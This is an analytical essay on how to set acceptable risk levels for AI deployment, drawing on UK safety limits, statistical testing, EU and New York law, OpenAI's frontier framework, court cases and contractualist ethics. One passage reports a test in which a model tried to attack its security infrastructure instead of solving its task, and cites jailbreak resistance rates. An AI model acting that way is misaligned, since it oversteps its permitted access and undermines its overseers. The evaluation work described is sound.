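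*Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) formalizes this structure. The paper is about how an AI system should choose its actions, but the same rule works for choosing deployments. An option is admissible if its probability of violating a constraint is at most ε and its average loss in the worst cases (say, the worst 5%) is at most κ. The decision-maker then compares the expected benefits of only the admissible options.

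The order changes which model the agency ends up with. If w, the weight on a wrongful flag, is 0.1, the 400-flag model has the highest net benefit in the earlier table. A 1% ceiling rules it out before the comparison starts and leaves the agency with the 100-flag version, which finds 60 fewer frauds. Anyone who defends the ceiling has to think it is worth missing those 60 frauds.

### The British limits

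The best-known numerical limits on an individual's annual risk of death come from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety. HSE proposed them for nuclear power stations in 1988 and applied them more generally in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Except in exceptional circumstances, HSE regards a risk as unacceptable if it is above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear it for the wider good of society. It regards a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable and doesn't usually ask for further measures to reduce it. Risks in between are "tolerable", meaning that people put up with them for the sake of some benefit, on condition that whoever creates them keeps them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

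English case law gives ALARP its meaning. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a precaution costs £3 million and would on average prevent one death, a benefit the government's economists value at £2 million. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. But if "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the employer must spend up to £6 million, so ALARP requires the precaution. HSE sets no single multiple. Its inspectors mostly check whether a firm follows recognised good practice, and only sometimes expect a calculation like this one.

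Benefits therefore still count under HSE's scheme, but only when the risk is below the limit. A firm can't justify a risk of 1 in 500 to its workers by pointing to its profits or the usefulness of its product.

These limits need adjustment before anyone applies them to AI. HSE wrote them with factories and power stations in mind, which expose a limited number of workers and neighbours to risk. A chatbot might have 500 million users. If each of them faced a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death a year from using it, the risk to every individual would be broadly acceptable, but about 500 people would die each year. HSE also regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. That limit covers single accidents and wouldn't apply to 500 separate deaths, so the provider of a very widely used model would also need a limit on the total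 number of deaths.

### Do people accept risks or options?

Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues argued in *Acceptable Risk* (1981) that no level of risk is acceptable in itself. People choose between options, each with its own risks, costs and benefits. A patient may reasonably accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in an operation that should cure her, yet refuse a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of dying from a food colouring. If a safer operation becomes available, the risk of the old one stops being acceptable, even though its size hasn't changed.

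Fischhoff and colleagues were also wary of basing limits on the risks that people already run. People may live with a risk because they don't know about it or can't escape it. HSE's limit for workers is open to this objection, since it largely reflects the risk that workers in the most dangerous ordinary jobs already faced.

The objection seems right when someone is choosing for herself, but it is weaker when one party chooses the option and another bears the risk. The agency gains from the fraud it catches, while the honest applicant gains very little and was never asked about the other options. With a ceiling, she knows the most risk the agency may impose on her, however much it gains. HSE's scheme also keeps much of the comparison that Fischhoff and colleagues want, because a firm below the limit must still look for safer ways of working. And when the company making the decision profits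 from deployment, a ceiling fixed in advance is harder for it to skew in its own favor than a set of weights.

These replies don't fully answer the objection. The agency's caseworkers wrongly stop 5.1% of honest applicants (500 of 9,800), so they exceed a 1% ceiling by even more than the model does. The agency can respond by flagging fewer people. But a hospital whose doctors miss too many strokes can't stop seeing patients, and if a ceiling ruled out a model that missed half as many, the worse practice would continue. A ceiling therefore works best when not deploying the system is tolerable. This is usually easier to argue for a frontier model, since people can keep using the previous one, than for a tool that would replace a bad public service.

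### Fixing the failure rate before the test

A limit on risk has no effect unless someone can tell whether a system meets it. Levy and Perl (2026) propose a two-stage certificate in *Bounding the Black Box*. First, a competent authority sets δ, the highest failure rate that society will tolerate, and ε, the range of input variation (such as glare, sensor noise or rewording) over which that limit must hold. The developer then tests the system, which passes if a statistical upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than δ.

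Levy and Perl insist that δ must come from public deliberation and be recorded before any testing, because no engineering result can determine it. They compare it to a speed limit, which implies a number of deaths that society will accept for the sake of mobility. They leave open who has the authority to set δ. Setting it before testing removes a temptation, since a developer that has already measured a failure rate of 0.8% will easily find reasons for a limit of 1%.

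The test they recommend takes an input the system classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the highest confidence score the system gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal curve, with or without a mathematical transformation, the curve gives the chance that an alteration will cause an error. A second procedure averages the result over many photographs and adds a margin for sampling error. The tester doesn't need access to the model's internals.

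I think the order of decisions is the best part of the proposal. The test is weaker than the word "certificate" suggests. It starts from photographs that the system already gets right, so a braking system that missed one pedestrian in twenty in clear weather could pass. The accuracy of the test's estimates is also a problem when δ is small. Levy and Perl report that the estimates came within 1% of exact calculations for small networks of 300 neurons, and within 0.17 percentage points in a check on text with typing errors. Those errors would hardly matter if δ were 5%, but if δ were 0.1%, an error of 0.17 points would be larger than δ.

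The proposal's worked example, an automatic emergency brake, takes its δ of one in a billion per hour from aviation, where experts arrived at it over decades. The example therefore omits the deliberation about cars that the proposal calls for, and it includes no measurements from a real brake. Aviation also shows a limit of certificates in general. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after software that worked as specified pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Because the specification itself was at fault, testing the software against it would not have revealed the danger.

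A system usually meets several kinds of conditions, and Levy and Perl allow a single δ to cover all of them. They multiply the failure rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs, ωᵢ, and require the sum to stay within the limit:

Σ ωᵢ × P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ δ

Suppose, with invented figures, that the camera lens is scratched in 2% of uses, and that the brake fails 1 time in 100 with a scratched lens and 1 time in 2,000 with a clean one. The brake passes a δ of 1 in 1,000 because its overall failure rate is 0.0002 + 0.00049, or 0.00069, but a driver with a scratched lens faces a failure rate ten times the limit. The authority that sets δ must therefore also decide whether it applies on average or to the person at greatest risk. HSE stated its limits per individual for this reason.

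### How many trials it takes

The simplest test counts failures. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show at 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs enough trials that a system exactly at the limit would survive them all no more than 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

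Supporting a failure rate limit of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if one failure is allowed. As a rule of thumb, n trials without failure support a limit of about 3/n, so a limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many trials, and a limit of one in a billion requires about three billion.

Levy and Perl's method needs many more because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error. They concede that the bound is "notoriously conservative" and could force developers to abandon models that are safe enough. For a δ of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the method would require about 1.5 million test images, even if none of them revealed any risk of failure. For a δ of one in a billion at the 99% confidence they mention, it would require about two billion billion. Nobody could test their brake on that many images, so a regulator would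 have to choose a looser δ or accept another kind of evidence.

Three thousand prompts are also seldom 3,000 independent trials, because testers often write a few scenarios and generate variants of each. With 30 scenarios, 100 variants of each and a correlation of 0.5 between variants of the same scenario, the usual correction divides 3,000 by 1 + (99 × 0.5), leaving the equivalent of about 59 trials. No failures in 59 trials would support a limit of roughly 1 in 20. But testers can't simply drop the variants, because wording can affect whether a model refuses. Stanovsky and colleagues (2025), whom Levy and Perl cite, found that small changes in form made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5–20%.

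The trials also have to resemble real use. The benefits agency can draw a fair sample from last year's applications, provided the rules and the applicants haven't changed much. A developer about to release a general-purpose model doesn't know what people will ask of it, and their requests will change once they discover what it can do. Attackers make this much worse, because if one prompt in a million gets past the safeguards, a random sample will almost certainly miss it, while an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Levy and Perl's certificate doesn't cover attacks, inputs outside ε, or changes in the environment after testing.

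A test score may be weak evidence of how often a model will fail in use, as the results for GPT-6 Astra show. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests that gave a model the chance to attack surrounding security infrastructure when it should have been solving a hacking task. With no safeguards active, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra never did. If there were 100 tests, Astra's true rate could still be almost 3%, and if there were 3,000 it could be 0.1%. Its rate in real work could be different again if the tests don't resemble that work.

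OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, and Sol 59%, in tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would get past Astra's refusals more than half the time. The chance of serious misuse may be much lower, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitors accounts, but nobody can calculate it from the refusal rate alone.

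### What law and company policy call acceptable

Rules for AI often require an acceptable level of risk without setting one. The table compares four of them with HSE's limits.

| Rule | Harm it covers | Probability it sets | Who judges whether the risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's limits | Death of an individual; accidents that kill 50 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public; 1 in 5,000 for large accidents | The firm, subject to HSE |
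| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | None | The provider |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risks from the most capable general-purpose models | None | The developer, by criteria it writes |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | None | The developer |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None | OpenAI's leadership |

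Article 9 of the AI Act sets out a process for managing the risks of high-risk systems, which include many that public authorities use to decide on benefits. The provider must remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it can't remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The article then requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable". It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so a danger that no redesign could reduce may fall outside it.

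Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand. Levy and Perl ask for the threshold to be set before the test too, but they also ask for public deliberation about it, and Article 9 lets the provider choose the threshold without any. They cite legal scholars who complain that providers largely certify their own compliance.

The instruction to reduce risk as far as technically feasible looks stricter than ALARP, because it contains no explicit comparison of cost with risk. This strictness can backfire, because a provider that can't do everything feasible will weigh costs anyway, and the regulator may not see how. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino (2023) argued that similar wording in the draft, "as far as possible", was unworkable, and preferred a test of reasonableness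 that openly involves value judgments.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), a voluntary means of complying with the Act, has a separate step for accepting risk. The developer defines tiers for each systemic risk, mainly by what a model can do, explains how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and allows a safety margin. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must not go ahead until it has dealt with it. The Code therefore leaves the developer to decide which risks are unacceptable. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise describes its assessments as containing "explicit determinations of risk acceptability".

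OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote partly to comply with the Code, has three tiers for cyber offence. A model in the highest tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. The tiers describe capabilities, and OpenAI doesn't mark any of them as unacceptable. OpenAI hasn't worked out tiers for harmful manipulation and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release.

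New York came closer to setting a legal limit. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor signed the bill that December, and Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* noted afterward that it didn't quantify "unreasonable". The governor signed the amended, final version in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* describes the final version's central concept as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to catastrophic harm.

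The ban on release doesn't seem to have survived in the final law. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* lists the law's main duties as transparency reports, incident reports, registration, a public safety framework and regular summaries of the risks from internal use. It lists no prohibition. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly describes the frontier laws of New York, California and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A large developer's framework must cover how it makes deployment decisions, but the law apparently doesn't specify when it must decide against release. Judges apply standards of reasonableness all the time, so they could have enforced the ban even though "unreasonable risk" was vague. HSE's rule for large accidents concerns harm on a similar scale and also sets a frequency, which New York's final definition lacks.

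### OpenAI's thresholds in use

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025, the latest version found) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it opens up a new kind of route. In biology, High means the model can help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat, beyond what 2021 tools allowed. Critical means it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or, when connected to laboratory equipment, complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

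When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the model's capability, the associated risks, how well the safeguards work and the baseline risk from other companies' models. The list doesn't include benefits, so on paper OpenAI has an acceptable-risk standard. Anthropic has given up its absolute acceptable-risk standard.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on an online forum, approves of the general directions for safeguards against misuse but calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". It also describes biological and cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes when a company can withdraw a model, because small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse. That is a reason to tolerate more uncertainty about models that a developer hosts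 itself, but it would not hold if the first serious misuse were large-scale.

OpenAI's earlier policy came closer to setting a limit. According to Fortune (2025), the company had said it wouldn't release any model above a "medium" risk. The 2025 revision dropped the low and medium levels, on the ground that they played no part in the company's preparedness work in practice. It also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions constrain OpenAI, but the public gets little assurance from a limit that can rise because a competitor is careless.

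On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused any Astra work that didn't meet stricter controls. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than the framework and would revise it. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk for release.

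Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote there that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Instead, it described the safeguards in blog posts, continued the work that met its new controls, and made the release decision under the old text. Whether OpenAI followed the framework depends on whether the new controls met a Critical standard, which OpenAI decided for itself.

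In practice, a Critical rating has led to stronger safeguards and narrower access, but it hasn't prevented release. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released another model rated Critical, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers in November. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as highly severe. This benefit is a good reason to let defenders have the model, but it can't show that the risk was low enough.

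OpenAI did delay parts of Astra's development out of caution, and it estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the inference (the running of models) it covers. An ALARP test would also compare the cost of the next safeguard with the risk it would remove. OpenAI's posts about Astra contain no such comparison, so an outsider can't tell whether the company stopped adding safeguards because more would have cost grossly too much for the risk they removed or because it wanted to release the model.

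### When nobody can estimate the probability

Even if OpenAI and the lawmakers had chosen a numerical limit, it might not have settled whether the worst risks were acceptable. HSE's limit for large accidents comes to about 1 in 500 per decade, which falls inside Anthropic's range for a catastrophe with a novel biological weapon (1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50). The risk could therefore be above or below the limit, and further argument about the limit wouldn't help.

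This is the main argument for qualitative thresholds, which describe what a model can do without stating a probability of harm. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions, because the estimates aren't yet reliable enough. A tester can give novices a model and observe whether they complete the steps of a laboratory procedure, but can't observe the annual probability of a bioterrorist attack. A capability threshold can also trigger precautions before the first accident, when there are no accident statistics to consult.

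I find this persuasive as a rule for when to start adding safeguards, but much less so as a rule for when to stop. A developer whose system meets the criterion "can help a novice create a known threat" knows that it has a problem, but not how reliable its safeguards must be before release. A regulator could fill part of this gap by using the HSE inspectors' method and requiring each developer to match recognised good practice unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate. This requires no estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and a developer could use a safety case to argue that it met the requirement. The drawback is that recognised practice in a young industry may be weak.

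Replacing a description with a measurement can also make a threshold worse. In late November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to prove they had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026, in Greek). The limits would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. For the first limit, OpenAI would judge safeguards mainly by whether people can still monitor what the models are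 doing, which bears much more directly on the danger but isn't measured by perplexity.

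## Rights, proportionality and justifiability to each person affected

A deployment can stay below a limit on average risk and still treat some people much worse than others. On the view that a deployment must be justifiable to each person it affects, that difference can be enough to make it wrong. The deployer must be able to give a reason to each person exposed to the risk, and a large gain to other people isn't automatically such a reason. Versions of this view appear in human rights law, in its test of proportionality, and in contractualist moral philosophy.

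The benefits agency's model wrongly flags 280 of 9,800 honest applicants, or 2.9% on average. Suppose 140 of them are among the 1,000 honest applicants who rent rooms in shared houses, because the model treats several names at one address as a sign of an undeclared partner. Each of these tenants then faces a 14% chance of a wrongful flag. The other 8,800 honest applicants, with the remaining 140 flags, each face a chance of about 1.6%.

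The model still finds 120 frauds and flags 280 honest people, so its net benefit hasn't changed. Suppose the caseworkers' 500 wrongful stops fall evenly, giving every honest applicant a 5.1% chance of being stopped. The agency can then truthfully tell 8,800 people that the model lowers their risk, but it has to tell the tenants that the model nearly triples theirs.

### The legal test

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A public authority may interfere with it only "in accordance with the law", and only if necessary in a democratic society for one of several listed aims, such as preventing crime. Necessity depends mostly on proportionality, which English judges divide into four questions, following the Supreme Court in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013). Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right? Is the measure rationally connected to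 the aim? Could the authority have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the aim? Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

Two judgments from 2020 show how this works for automated systems. The Hague District Court, in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), ruled on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting benefit and tax fraud. It linked files from several public bodies, using up to 17 categories of data, and awarded points for indicators of risk. If a case scored above a cut-off, government analysts reviewed it and could issue a risk report marking the person as worth investigating. The report could stay on a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

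In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered police use of live facial recognition. Cameras on police vehicles or poles captured the faces of passers-by, and software compared them with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. An officer checked each possible match before anyone intervened, and the system immediately deleted the biometric data of people who didn't match. The police may have scanned 500,000 faces in about 50 deployments. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged two deployments in Cardiff and the continuing use of the system.

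### Clear rules come first

Before a court considers proportionality, it asks whether the interference has a legal basis that is public and clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. South Wales Police failed at this step because its officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The Hague District Court found the SyRI legislation unlawful on another ground, so it didn't decide whether the legislation was clear enough.

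In April 2026, the High Court considered a similar challenge to the facial recognition policy of London's Metropolitan Police in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). The software had matched one of the claimants, a community worker named Shaun Thompson, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints. According to Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*, the court found that the policy adequately constrained how and where officers could use the technology. Thompson said he would appeal.

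The two judges stressed that clarity and proportionality are separate questions, and the claimants had raised only the first. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. A clear rule can still permit something unjustifiable. For example, the benefits agency could announce that it will freeze the payments of anyone who shares an address with three other adults, and every tenant would know whether the rule applied to her.

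### Aims, effectiveness and milder means

Neither system failed because of its aim. The Dutch government cited €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud, and The Hague District Court accepted that there was a pressing social need to act. When the claimants objected that SyRI's projects had produced no results, the court answered that European case law didn't require the state to show beforehand that the system would be effective.

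This is a serious weakness in the test. The welfare model that Amsterdam tried and dropped might well have passed this step, even though it was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. Yet someone whose privacy the state invades for no benefit has about as good a complaint as anyone could.

The question about less intrusive measures received little attention in either case. Bridges's lawyers made no submissions on it. The SyRI claimants argued that stricter checks on applications would make later investigations unnecessary, but the court thought they had offered too few facts to show this.

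The same question could decide the benefits agency's case. Suppose the agency freezes each flagged payment of £100 a week for six weeks while it investigates. If it kept paying, it would give the 120 fraudulent applicants an extra £72,000, though it might recover some of that money. The 280 honest people would receive £168,000 on time, and the agency would still find every fraud it finds now. The freeze therefore looks hard to defend as necessary, although the tenants would still face far more investigations than anyone else if it ended.

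### Fair balance

SyRI failed at the last step because nobody outside the government could check it. The state kept the risk model and its indicators secret so that people couldn't adapt their behaviour to them. The Hague District Court therefore couldn't verify the state's claim that SyRI used a simple decision tree. It also couldn't tell whether the safeguards were enough to stop the system from linking people to fraud because they were poor or had an immigrant background. That was a real risk, given how much data SyRI could process and its use of risk profiles. No independent body reviewed a project as a whole before it began. The court said that using SyRI only in "problem districts", as the state had done, was not necessarily disproportionate in itself. It ruled that the provisions governing SyRI had no binding effect on the successful claimants and the people they represented. Privacy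 First, one of those claimants, reports that the government didn't appeal.

The court didn't find that SyRI actually discriminated. It accepted that authorities may use risk profiles in some circumstances, and it suggested that other legal safeguards might compensate for secrecy. It didn't decide whether a risk report was an automated decision of the kind that EU data protection law restricts, or whether the legislation breached the rights to a fair hearing and an effective remedy. The court might have upheld a transparent SyRI with independent review. The judgment would help the tenants to discover their 14% but not to judge whether it is too high.

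In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal considered the balance fair. One deployment had led to two arrests, and the other had identified someone who had made a bomb threat at the same event a year earlier. The system had processed and discarded Bridges's data almost instantly. His lawyers argued that the judges should count the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned. The judges replied that a negligible effect doesn't gain weight because other people experience it too: "It is not a question of simple multiplication." But they accepted that it may be right to count everyone when somebody challenges a general policy.

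This reasoning weighs the intrusion on each person separately but counts the benefit to the whole community, which consists largely of small gains in security to many people. If small intrusions don't add up, it is unclear why small benefits should. The scale of scanning has also grown since 2020. Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn’t over* reports that the Metropolitan Police scanned 4.2 million faces in a single year. Thompson and his co-claimant didn't argue proportionality when they challenged the general policy, so the court had no occasion to decide whether scanning on that scale is proportionate.

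South Wales Police also lost on the equality duty, which is separate from the proportionality test and matters more to the tenants. The duty requires British public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. An officer had reviewed 290 alerts and seen no sign of bias. Of the 102 alerts for women, 82% were false, compared with 66% of the 188 alerts for men. But the officer didn't know how many women and men had walked past the cameras, so he couldn't calculate how likely an innocent person of either sex was to trigger a false alert.

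The Court of Appeal didn't find the software biased. It held that the force should have taken reasonable steps to find out, even during a trial and even though the manufacturer wouldn't disclose its training data. The benefits agency has less excuse than the police, because it holds a file on every applicant and could calculate the tenants' risk in an afternoon. (The EU's AI Act requires some deployers to consider harms to particular groups through a fundamental rights impact assessment.)

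### What a person could reasonably reject

The courts ask whether a balance is fair but offer no general account of fairness. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers one, contractualism, on which an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, Scanlon compares the strongest individual objection to permitting the act with the strongest individual objection to forbidding it, without adding together different people's objections.

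In an example of Scanlon's, a technician in a television station is receiving painful electric shocks, and the only way to rescue him at once is to interrupt a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks the station must stop the broadcast however many millions are watching, because no single viewer's loss comes close to the technician's pain. The benefits agency's case is similar in that the loss is spread over many people. If each of the 120 frauds costs £5,000 and a million taxpayers share the £600,000 equally, then on his reasoning the tenant's objection should be weighed against one taxpayer's objection to losing 60p, not against the total.

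The theory is harder to apply to risk, since most of the tenants will never be wrongly flagged. *Ex ante* contractualism weighs each person's objection by her prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so a 14% chance of a frozen payment counts for much less than the certainty of one. *Ex post* contractualism gives full weight to the objections of the people who are actually harmed, however unlikely the harm was.

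The difference is very large for police facial recognition. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* reports that the Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million faces in a year with 12 false alerts, fewer than one per 250,000 scans. The average passer-by therefore has almost nothing to object to beforehand, but a man in Thompson's position can object afterwards that officers detained him and threatened to arrest him because of a computer's mistake.

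### Frick's case for looking at prospects

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view with an example about vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. About 1,000 children will die if the authorities choose the second. An ex post contractualist would therefore have to choose the first, because a child who dies has a much stronger objection than a child who survives with a paralysed leg.

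Frick thinks this is a mistake. If there were only one child, her parents could reasonably choose the second vaccine for her sake. Having other children in the same position doesn't make that choice any worse for her. The authorities can therefore justify the second vaccine to every child by pointing to her own prospects, without adding up benefits to different children.

The benefits agency can't use this argument for its current model, because the model doesn't improve everyone's prospects. But suppose its engineers remove the shared-address indicator, and the resulting version has the same error rate for tenants as for everyone else.

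| Option | Frauds found | Honest people wrongly stopped | A tenant's chance | Anyone else's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 120 | 500 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Original model | 120 | 280 | 14% | 1.6% |
| Adjusted model | 105 | 294 | 3% | 3% |

The adjusted model finds fewer frauds and stops more honest people than the original, so the original is better by the net-benefit standard, however much weight a wrongful flag is given. The adjusted model is better on the ex ante view. A tenant can object that her chance of a wrongful flag is 11 percentage points higher under the original. Anyone else can object to the adjusted model only that it raises his chance by 1.4 points, and each taxpayer's share of the loss from the 15 missed frauds is less than 8p.

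### What the critics say

The ex ante view depends on what people know, which gives a deployer a reason not to investigate the risks. Before the model is audited, the agency can describe each tenant's risk as 2.9%, but after the audit it is 14%. If the agency then runs the model silently on this year's files and compares its flags with the results of full investigations, it will know the names of 280 honest people who are certain to be wrongly flagged. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that ex ante views treat information about identity as morally significant when it should be irrelevant. Thompson's case illustrates the difficulty. An average passer-by had a tiny chance of a false match, but Thompson's chance may have been far higher from the start because brothers tend to look alike.

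Part of the answer is to require the deployer to use information it could reasonably obtain, as the Court of Appeal did under the equality duty, so that the agency can't weaken the tenants' objections by declining to do an audit. Bastian Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* goes further and proposes discounting objections by objective risk, the chance that exists in the world, instead of risk that reflects someone's ignorance. If a model always gives the same output for the same file, the files already determine who will be flagged once the applications are in. On this view, 280 people arguably have an undiscounted objection before the agency runs the model.

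Another difficulty is that a lottery selecting a few people for lethal medical experiments might improve everyone's chance of survival, even though the experimenters would then have to force the losers to take part. Frick responds by dividing a policy into stages and argues that each stage must be justifiable to each person given what is known at that point. For the agency, running the model is one stage and freezing a payment is another. By the second stage, an official is dealing with a named person and knows that 70% of flagged people are honest, so she needs a better reason than the screening's expected benefit to applicants in general.

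Korbinian Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* concludes that contractualists should adopt the ex post approach, because the alternative has implications that most of them would find very hard to accept. But a purely ex post view doesn't protect the tenants as a group, because six weeks without money is just as bad for someone outside the group. All three options in the table leave some honest people without money for six weeks, so the strongest objection to each is the same. If the number of victims then breaks the tie, the original model is the best option because it has the fewest, 280.

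Suikkanen proposes a synthesis that counts both the harm people actually suffer and the risk they live under. This fits the tenants' case well, because a tenant who knows she has a one-in-seven chance of losing her income for six weeks may save money she needs for food, or not apply at all, even if the model never flags her. The agency must still judge how much weight to give that anxiety compared with a frozen payment.

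*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain why victims of a socially beneficial but risky practice should be compensated afterwards. If the risk was justifiable to them beforehand, they seem to have no complaint left. Yet most people would think the agency owes something to an honest tenant who has missed her rent. The Metropolitan Police paid Thompson a settlement after he challenged its earlier policy, though settling needn't be an admission that it owed him compensation. An ex ante contractualist could make compensation part of the original policy, which would improve everyone's prospects, but compensation would then be a term of the bargain and not a response to the victim's injury.

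### Hansson's equitable system

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others. He points out that a society couldn't function if this right had no exceptions. He therefore proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if and only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger each other, but each also gains from being able to drive.

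Hansson's criterion applies to the whole system, so the agency doesn't have to show that each check benefits the person being checked. Honest applicants gain from a welfare system that can detect fraud, since widespread fraud would probably lead to cuts. This could justify some risk to a tenant, but it doesn't explain why tenants, who make up about a tenth of honest applicants, should bear half of the errors. The agency would have a better case if it kept paying during investigations and compensated people for its mistakes, or if other checks fell more heavily on other groups. SyRI would have had trouble meeting the criterion, since the state used it only in "problem districts".

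Hansson's criterion is less precise than it looks. Almost any applicant is better off in a welfare system with a biased model than with no welfare system at all, so if that were the comparison, nearly every abuse would count as working to her advantage. The system should instead be compared with a feasible one without the unfairness, such as the one with the adjusted model. Hansson also gives no formula for deciding when a distribution of risk is equitable, so two officials who disagree about the tenants could both appeal to his criterion.

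A frontier AI company's overall case for benefits usually leaves out whether each person exposed to the risks also gains. A farmer who never uses a chatbot still bears some of the risk that somebody will use one to make a biological weapon. The company may say that its models will speed up the discovery of medicines, but to meet Hansson's criterion, it would have to show that the farmer is likely to receive those medicines, or that she gains in some other way from the system that exposes her.

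### Does it forbid nearly every risk?

Almost any useful activity will eventually kill someone if enough people take part in it. The chatbot in the earlier example kills about 500 of its 500 million users a year, and on the ex post view each death outweighs any one user's convenience. The same reasoning would seem to prohibit air travel and most construction.

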